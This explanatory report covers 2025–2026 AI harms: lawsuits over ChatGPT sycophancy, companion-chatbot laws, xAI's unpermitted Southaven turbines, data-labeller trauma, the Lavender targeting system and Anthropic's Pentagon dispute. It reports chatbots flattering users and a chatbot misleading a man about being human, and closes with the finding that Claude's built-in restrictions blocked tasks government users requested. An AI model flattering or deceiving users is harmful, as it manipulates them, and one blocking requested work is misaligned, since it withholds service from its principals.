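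On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state sued in its own courts. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about testing autonomous agents. Many of the arguments follow those in the cases Meta settled in August.

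The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. The GPT-4o episode suggests that OpenAI preferred a version that users returned to and gave too little weight to a warning, but not that anyone there wanted users to become dependent. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships". The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, so it does not require proof of such a plan.

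OpenAI released its less flattering model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. The Raine family sued almost three weeks later, so the lawsuit cannot explain that change. OpenAI added other safeguards after the suit, including alerts to parents when a child seems likely to self-harm and a more restrictive version for teenagers. ChatGPT now also suggests breaks during long sessions.

### Laws on companion chatbots

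Several states have passed their own laws. New York requires companion chatbots to tell people they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and Maine also requires disclosure. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to state clearly that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might think it is. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone the operator injures by breaking the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

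Reminders deal with only part of the problem. Wongbandue's whole exchange with Billie was about a thousand words long, so a notice every three hours might never have appeared. The chat began with a notice, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. A ban on false answers to a direct question would have suited his case better. Labels also do little against flattery, since participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues were just as easily swayed when they knew the advice came from AI.

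Those researchers want regulators to test models for sycophancy before release. After the April update, OpenAI promised to run such tests itself and to hold back a model that failed, even if users liked it in tests. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has done so. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

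## Harms to people who are not customers: data-centre neighbours and data workers

After an update made ChatGPT flatter people too much, users complained and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. A family living beside a data centre's power plant cannot put that kind of pressure on the company that runs it, and neither can a worker in Nairobi who labels descriptions of violence so that a chatbot can learn to avoid them. They do not buy the product, so the company can ignore them without losing a sale, and any pressure has to come from regulators, courts or the press.

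### Gas turbines at xAI's data centres

Elon Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

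The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires anyone building a large source of pollution to first get a permit, which regulators use to set emission limits and require pollution controls. Different rules cover mobile equipment, such as a generator that spends a few weeks on a building site. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines in Southaven, just across the state line from Colossus 2, would need no permit. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, as Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

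Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The 12-month limit applied to each turbine rather than to the site. On that reading, a company could run a power station indefinitely by replacing each turbine after eleven months.

xAI had already run turbines without permits in Memphis. The fullest chronology is SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, from the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent the civil rights organisation NAACP against the company. xAI began installing turbines at Colossus 1 in mid-2024 and applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15. In April aerial photographs showed 35. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in operation.

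In June 2025 the NAACP gave formal notice that it would sue, which quickly led xAI to remove the turbines at Colossus 1 that had no permit. The county health department then approved the other 15 and adopted the view that temporary turbines need no permit. But two weeks after the county's decision, an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, under a different regulator, where the company went on to run a larger fleet of turbines. Taiwan's rules on scam advertising similarly pushed some scams into other countries.

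xAI started with 18 gas turbines in Southaven in summer 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 59, based on regulators' emails. Later that month the regulators counted 69. By then, Gaffney writes, the plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

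### What the turbines emit and what anyone has measured

Burning gas at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone irritates the lungs and can set off asthma attacks. The first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. Actual emissions may be lower. The estimates have risen as turbines have been added. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, in Tom's Hardware, gives an alleged total of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

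It is harder to establish how much of this pollution people breathe. At the request of TIME magazine, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite readings from before and after Colossus 1 opened. According to Oil & Gas Watch, peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by about 79%. According to SELC's chronology, the same research found an increase of 3% over the whole period, with the peaks in late 2024.

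The peak depends on a few bad days, and exhaust from every source in the city builds up when the air is still. The 3% change better reflects what residents breathe over a year, but traffic or weather could cause a change that small. Satellites also measure the gas through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so they cannot show how much is at street level or which chimney it came from.

The city of Memphis commissioned its own tests in June 2025. A contractor sampled the air at three sites on two days and found no pollutant at a dangerous level. Unlike the satellites, the contractor measured the air at ground level, where people breathe. But two days of sampling would probably miss occasional peaks like those in the satellite data. The contractor also did not test for ozone. A low ozone reading next to the turbines would have been weak reassurance, because ozone takes hours to form, often miles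 downwind.

The results are therefore compatible. Air near Colossus 1 may have been acceptable on most days and much worse on a few. Finding out how much the turbines contributed would require about a year of monitoring upwind and downwind of them.

Researchers at Empower Analytics modelled the fine particles from the permanent plant that xAI planned for Southaven and estimated tens of millions of dollars in damage to health. SELC released the study, whose estimate depends on assumptions about how the particles spread and how many illnesses they cause. The American Lung Association gave the surrounding county an F for ozone in 2026, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*. That grade is based on readings from before the Southaven turbines arrived, so xAI added nitrogen oxides to air that already had too much ozone.

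Gaffney describes the noise inside nearby homes as a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves. A $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. One family's children told her the noise keeps them awake. Residents have brought a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and an elementary school is a mile away.

### How the permit dispute developed

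At first xAI could reasonably say that it was following its regulator's advice, but this became harder on 9 January 2026, when the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its standards for turbines and stated that even portable or temporary ones need permits. Five days later xAI applied to run 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, but it kept running the temporary ones. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reports that a journalist's drone filmed them in operation nearly two weeks after the EPA's statement. The NAACP gave notice of a second lawsuit in February, and xAI added six more turbines in March.

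Mississippi approved the 41 permanent turbines on 10 March, eight weeks after xAI applied, a period SELC calls absurdly short for such a permit. If xAI had applied when it bought the site in July 2025 and the state had moved at the same speed, the company would have had its permit by mid-September. That weakens the argument that xAI had no time to wait, since a decision would have taken months at most, not years. The turbines and their pollution controls can take much longer to obtain than the permit.

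The NAACP sued in April 2026, asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Those penalties may be small compared with what xAI stands to gain. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. The first 27 turbines could generate 495 megawatts, so at the lower figure they would support almost $5 billion of revenue a year, or about $13.6 million a day. If a court treated each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, a quarter of the daily revenue.

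The maximum penalty could still harm xAI financially, because revenue is not profit and Colossus 2 spends much of its time training Grok rather than serving paying customers. However, xAI would pay only if it lost, perhaps years later, and courts often set penalties well below the maximum. A company that expects this has good commercial reasons to start running the turbines before any dispute over them is settled.

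In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's pollution suit over xAI's turbines. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that EPA head Lee Zeldin backed the request. The EPA had said in January that such turbines need permits. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but not end it, according to *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026). *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that four days later the government filed a claim asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection.

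On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that Mississippi had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that the state's opinion did not bind her and that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but her ruling removes the company's main defence.

xAI had already agreed with Mississippi in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It said this would take a year, and by the end of August it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The lawsuit may have prompted the agreement. But the first turbines were also about to reach the 12-month limit, and xAI had a permit for their replacements, so the company might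 have removed them anyway.

The permanent plant is going ahead. The state's permit board upheld its approval of the 41 turbines after a two-day hearing in November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026) reports that xAI could owe $6.1 million for alleged violations of its water permits. At $10 million per megawatt per year, 495 megawatts would bring in $6.1 million in about 11 hours.

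### Jobs and national security as reasons for speed

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests" and cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The investment creates few permanent jobs. The Southaven development should eventually include six data centres and generate 100 jobs, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, which works out to about $200 million per job. Builders and suppliers also gain, and so does anyone who benefits from the taxes, though Harress notes that data centres in Mississippi receive large tax incentives that sometimes last for decades.

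Officials can arrange for neighbours to share in the gains. Memphis has set aside a quarter of its tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to the company's facilities. But the Southaven turbines burn gas in Mississippi to power a data centre in Tennessee, so the people nearest the exhaust live in a different state from the city that taxes the data centre.

The federal government argued that national security was at stake. Cameron Stanley, a Pentagon official, said under oath that Grok was one of only four advanced commercial models able to support national-security work. He warned that cutting the data centre's power would make it harder to keep pace with adversaries, as Washington often argues about China. The Pentagon was defending one of its own suppliers, having awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million the year before.

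Stanley may be right about Grok's value, but his argument for keeping the electricity on is compatible with requiring permits and pollution controls. For decades, large gas plants have used catalysts to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. His argument would justify unpermitted turbines only if no cleaner supply could have been ready in time, but xAI could have applied for its permit six months earlier.

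The EPA has since loosened other rules. In July 2026 it announced that its Acid Rain Program does not cover power plants that are not connected to the public grid (EPA, 2026). Burning gas causes little acid rain, but the programme also requires plants to measure their emissions continuously, so the change could leave less data about the plants that AI companies build for themselves. *EPA Is Limiting Public Input on Data Centers* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that the agency moved in August to limit public comment on data centres, and *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports more proposals in September. These changes alone do not prove regulatory capture, because a government that wants data centres built quickly has a strategic interest in weaker rules even if no company asks for them.

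### The people who label the data

AI companies also pay people to look at material most users never see. A model meant to recognise descriptions of child abuse has to learn from examples that someone has read and labelled. Social media companies employ *content moderators* for similar work. Moderators decide whether a post breaks the rules, and their decisions can help train the software that screens later posts.

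AI developers usually get data labelled through a contractor, which recruits the workers, sets their wages and shifts, and provides any counselling. The developer defines the categories and pays the contractor for each hour or each batch of labels. The workers sign confidentiality agreements and may not know which company they are working for. The developer sees the finished labels but need not see how the workers are coping, so the contract can keep problems from reaching the people with the money to address them.

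Billy Perrigo described one such chain in TIME in January 2023. In late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi. Around three dozen workers labelled passages about sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2, depending on seniority and performance. One worker told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about bestiality in front of a child.

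Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also paid for buildings, managers and benefits. It said it expected workers to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, while workers recalled 150 to 250. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health.

Low pay saved OpenAI little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Paying workers an extra $1.50 an hour, which would have roughly doubled the lowest wages, would have cost $24,000. OpenAI could easily have afforded that, so greed is a poor explanation for the wages. More likely, nobody at OpenAI was responsible for asking what the workers earned, and the contract made it easy not to ask. Sama had a stronger interest in low wages because it kept whatever it did not spend.

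Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which OpenAI had asked it to collect sexual and violent images. Some of the images Sama delivered were illegal under US law. OpenAI said it had never asked for illegal material and blamed a miscommunication. When the contracts ended, the workers lost their bonus for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs.

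### Trauma among Facebook's moderators in Kenya

The strongest medical evidence comes from people who moderated Facebook for Sama in Nairobi between 2019 and 2023. A group of 185 sued Meta and its contractors, and 144 volunteered for a psychiatric assessment. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and described the symptoms as severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. Most of the moderators had left the job at least a year before. His report reached the court in December 2024.

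A psychiatrist's diagnosis is better evidence than a questionnaire, and symptoms that last for a year after someone leaves a job are unlikely to be ordinary stress. But the 144 moderators had all joined a lawsuit and then volunteered to be assessed, and moderators who felt well had less reason to do either, so the figures cannot be used to estimate what share of all moderators have PTSD. Some of the group had also come to Kenya from countries at war, and without a comparison group, the assessment could not separate the effects of the work from those of earlier experiences. Still, it is hard to believe that watching killings and child abuse for a living contributed little to their symptoms.

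Meta declined to discuss the medical reports because of the lawsuit. It said it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and provide counselling and round-the-clock support. It also said moderators can blur images, mute the sound or view material in black and white.

In a 2020 settlement, Facebook had already promised American moderators tools to mute videos and show them in black and white, along with regular sessions with licensed counsellors. It also agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, many of whom, like those in Kenya, worked for contractors. So by 2020 the company knew that the work could injure people. The settlement did not cover the moderators in Kenya, and whether they received equivalent protection in practice is in dispute.

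### Can workers sue the client?

Meta first argued in Kenya that it was a foreign company with no presence there, and that the moderators worked for Sama. The courts first considered this argument in a case brought by Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator who said Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. In February 2023 a Kenyan employment court refused to remove Meta from his case. In April another judge reached the same conclusion for the larger group of moderators, who had lost their jobs when Sama stopped doing moderation work. In an interim ruling that June, the same judge described Meta as the true employer because it controlled the work and the systems the moderators used. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in September 2024.

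These rulings established that Kenyan courts can hear the claims, but did not decide whether Meta caused the injuries. They still weaken the way subcontracting protects clients from liability. A client that may have to pay for trauma has a reason to ask its contractor about shift lengths and counselling before it signs, and to pay for shorter shifts and counselling.

The Kenyan government saw the litigation as a threat to employment. A bill introduced in 2024 would have made the outsourcing firm, not its client, responsible for workers' claims. That December, President William Ruto assured people in the industry that nobody would take them to court again. Kenya has very high youth unemployment, and Ruto has presented digital work as one way to reduce it. Like the governor of Mississippi, he had a political reason to side with the employer whether or not he doubted the harm.

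### Better than the alternatives?

Many of these jobs pay better than the alternatives. When Sama's staff were working for OpenAI, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52 an hour. The highest-paid labellers earned more than that and the lowest-paid somewhat less. Most Kenyans work in the informal economy, without a contract or guaranteed wage. Closing the labelling offices would leave many workers worse off, and some of the former moderators campaigning against the conditions want the industry to stay.

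This is a good argument against banning the work but a much weaker one against making it safer, because the jobs would still exist if people read fewer violent passages per shift and saw a counsellor afterwards. Workers also need to know what the job involves before they accept it. Several of Facebook's moderators said that recruiters had not told them what they would have to watch.

Harms to data workers are hard to address mainly because a client can move the work elsewhere. After Sama stopped doing content moderation, Meta moved some of the work to Ghana, to an office run by a subsidiary of the French outsourcing company Teleperformance. In April 2025 The Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that moderators there had suffered depression, anxiety and substance abuse, and that lawyers were preparing another case. Base pay started at about £64 a month. Teleperformance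 replied that, with allowances, local moderators earned roughly ten times Ghana's minimum wage. It denied mistreating anyone and said it screened applicants for resilience and gave moderators access to counsellors.

Also in 2025, the labour-rights group Equidem published interviews with 113 data labellers and moderators in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines, and recorded dozens of cases of psychological harm. Workers who have suffered may be more willing to talk to such a group, but Equidem also found that confidentiality agreements had frightened some people out of taking part. In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries met in Nairobi and formed an alliance to demand the same minimum standards everywhere, which would leave companies with less to gain from moving work between countries.

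In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi were labelling video from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Meta said that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI, as stated in its terms, and that it filters the material to protect privacy. The people filmed had also been exposed without their consent, and some of them were presumably customers.

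## AI in military targeting

People whom an army's software has marked as possible targets usually do not know it, so they cannot go to court as Facebook's moderators in Nairobi and xAI's neighbours in Southaven could. A government at war also has strong reasons not to slow the software down.

A *target-recommendation system* searches intelligence data for people or places that an armed force might attack and proposes them to an officer. To find people, it identifies what known fighters have in common, such as phone contacts, movements or shared chat groups, and scores everybody else by how closely they match. Commanders set a threshold, and an officer approves or rejects each person who scores above it. Other software then locates each approved person, and planners estimate how many civilians are nearby, choose a weapon and order the strike.

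Errors can enter at every stage. If the list of known fighters includes some civilians, the software learns to flag people like them. Lowering the threshold adds weaker matches, which a hurried officer may approve. Some errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, the software scores the brother highly because of the phone's history. The tracking software then follows the same phone to the brother's house, which appears to confirm the mistaken identification.

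### The reporting on Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a system is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had used AI to find targets. They said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

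In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after building a case against each one. On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The army then made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

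About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names Lavender had selected by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, they could treat a junior operative's name on the list almost as an order. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check would catch the error if a fighter had passed his phone to his wife, but not if he had passed it to his son.

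A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family's home, and the air force usually bombed the home at night. For junior targets it used unguided bombs, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders it permitted more than 100.

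### What a 10% error rate means

If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was wrongly marked, 3,700 people should not have been on it. But if the staff checked 400 names, the true error rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The rate also depends on who counts as Hamas. One officer asked whether the term covers someone who helps the group without pay, or who left it years ago.

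The threshold matters more. Like Meta's 95% cut-off for banning advertisers, it reflects how whoever sets it weighs two kinds of mistake, here missing a fighter and killing a civilian. A senior officer, B., said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 10% are civilians, and a looser one adds 17,000 people, of whom 30% are civilians. The full list contains 7,100 civilians, an error rate of 19%, even though the original test was accurate.

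Even a perfect target list would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths. Another officer described a typical calculation, in which one operative was at home with ten civilians. If an army bombs 100 such homes and 10% of the targets are misidentified civilians, it kills 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With no mistakes, it kills 100 militants and 1,000 civilians. If it keeps the 10% error rate but bombs 100 homes with only two bystanders each, it kills 210 civilians. The number of bystanders that commanders will accept therefore affects the civilian death toll far more than the software's accuracy does.

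The army could, at least in principle, have checked the names more carefully. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten-hour days could finish in under three weeks. The army may not have had 100 analysts to spare, and half an hour may not be enough to judge whether someone is a fighter, but it could have bombed fewer people while it checked.

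### The military's denial and what remains unverified

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require an analyst to verify each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also said that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that Hamas deliberately operates from homes, hospitals and schools. The six officers partly agreed on the last point, but said the army chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where there was no fighting.

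A 2023 lecture that +972 obtained seems to contradict the denial that Israel predicts who is a militant. The speaker, who headed an AI centre in Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a machine that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold for action. He also stressed that humans make the final decisions. The IDF's and the officers' accounts of how targets were checked can both be true, because the IDF described its directives and the officers described what they did.

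The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not confirm their accounts (Meyer, 2024, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*). No outsider has examined Lavender, the sample or the list. The number of marked people Israel attacked is unknown, so the claim that thousands died because of the program's decisions goes beyond the evidence.

The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it lasted only a week or two, while others described it continuing for longer. The army reportedly did not approve the automatic use of Lavender until about two weeks into the war, so if the first officer is right, Lavender probably contributed to fewer deaths than the article suggests.

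If the main account is accurate, the army had measured the errors and decided to accept them. One officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically". The officers said the practice later stopped because of American pressure, the need to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the destruction of so many homes that the tracking data no longer worked. None of them said that the army had found the error rate too high.

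### Military uses in 2025 and 2026

The United States has disclosed few details about its use of AI in combat. Its military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to a headline in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

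Commercial models have since spread through the department. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, obtained through a lawsuit, of the military's close relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A staff portal is not evidence that chatbots choose targets, since most of a defence ministry's work is administrative. But the public has no way of knowing whether the models are used only for administrative work. An official assurance that humans make the final decisions would not settle this, because officials said the same about Lavender.

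### Speed, rivals and the claim of precision

Commanders want these systems mainly because people are slow. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, an author whom +972 identified as the commander of Unit 8200 called human analysts a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023. That is more than 300 a day. Speed can also save lives on the army's own side, for example when the army finds a rocket crew before it fires.

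Governments also fear that rivals will not show the same restraint. An army that spends half an hour checking each target may lose to one that spends 20 seconds, and it cannot be sure how long its enemy spends. Meta makes a similar argument about teenagers moving to other apps, but a country has more to lose in a war than a company does when users leave. The argument is weaker for Gaza, where Hamas had nothing comparable to Israel's air force or targeting software.

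The third argument is that AI makes war more precise. Israel says that the Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings as targets, has reduced civilian casualties, but OPB reports that critics call this unproven. There is a serious case for the claim, since software can compare more evidence than a tired analyst and has no desire for revenge. B., who had lost people on 7 October, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that machine learning could make targeting more accurate and transparent, but adds that this depends entirely on how people use it, and that analysts and commanders must understand why the model chose a target.

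According to the officers, the army in Gaza used the time it saved to attack more people rather than to check them more carefully. It also accepted more civilian deaths per target than the United States had. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that low-level commanders were typically allowed no civilian deaths, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

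The death toll is consistent with the officers' account. Gaza's health ministry reported about 15,000 Palestinian deaths in the first six weeks. According to UN figures, more than half of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, as one would expect if an army bombs people at home. But these figures cannot isolate the effect of the software. Without Lavender, Israel might have run out of targets and bombed less, or it might have shelled whole districts with less idea of who was inside. A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI recommendations, using independent casualty counts, but no army publishes the data needed for this comparison.

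### Laws that leave armies out

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to test them, document their accuracy and allow for human oversight. Article 2(3) exempts any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs it. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so if an army passes its software to a police force, the Act applies, subject to separate exemptions for police and border agencies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights also excludes national defence. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

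These exclusions are weak evidence of regulatory capture. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. Governments still have a strategic interest in the exclusions, since they wrote them and benefit from them.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, still applies to an army that uses AI. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and do everything feasible to verify a target. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A 20-second check that cannot tell a male civilian from a fighter is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. A fixed allowance of 15 civilian deaths for every junior militant is hard to reconcile with the rule on excessive harm, which requires a judgement about each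 attack. The IDF denies that it made such judgements by category.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that target-recognition software counts as a means of warfare even when it runs in a data centre. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to its core rules on distinguishing civilians and avoiding excessive harm. The larger problem is enforcement, because armies mostly review their own weapons and investigate their own strikes, and they seldom publish the results. No outside body can demand a targeting system's error rate, whereas European regulators can do so for high-risk civilian systems.

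Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single military power can block it. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, more than 150 states backed further work in late 2025, while the United States and Russia voted against. Meyer notes that over 50 countries, not including Israel, Russia or China, have signed a non-binding American declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

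Even a treaty might not cover a system like Lavender. The talks concern weapons that select and attack a target without further human action, whereas an officer reportedly had to approve each name Lavender produced. Unless a treaty defined how carefully the officer must review each name, an army could comply with a 20-second check.

### Google and Microsoft

Company policies fill some of this gap, but a company can change them at any time. In 2018, employees pressed Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and pointed to growing global competition.

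That view may be sincere, and many people who would never work for an arms company share it. It also removed an obstacle to selling AI to one of the world's largest customers. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often gain more from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them. If so, a government is unlikely to object when a company drops such a limit. Reis sees workers as an alternative check, but acknowledges signs that they are less resistant to military work than before.

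Microsoft moved in the other direction, under pressure from its staff and the press. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own systems. In August The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. It already had the power to do this, so it probably acted because of new information, the publicity or both. Its other work for the Israeli military continued, and the unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

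### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented attempt by a government to remove a supplier's limits on how its AI is used. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do.

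The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept this. Otherwise he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which keeps a company out of defence work, or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without limits. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said its agreement also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

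Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, 2–1, under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions, and that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users requested.

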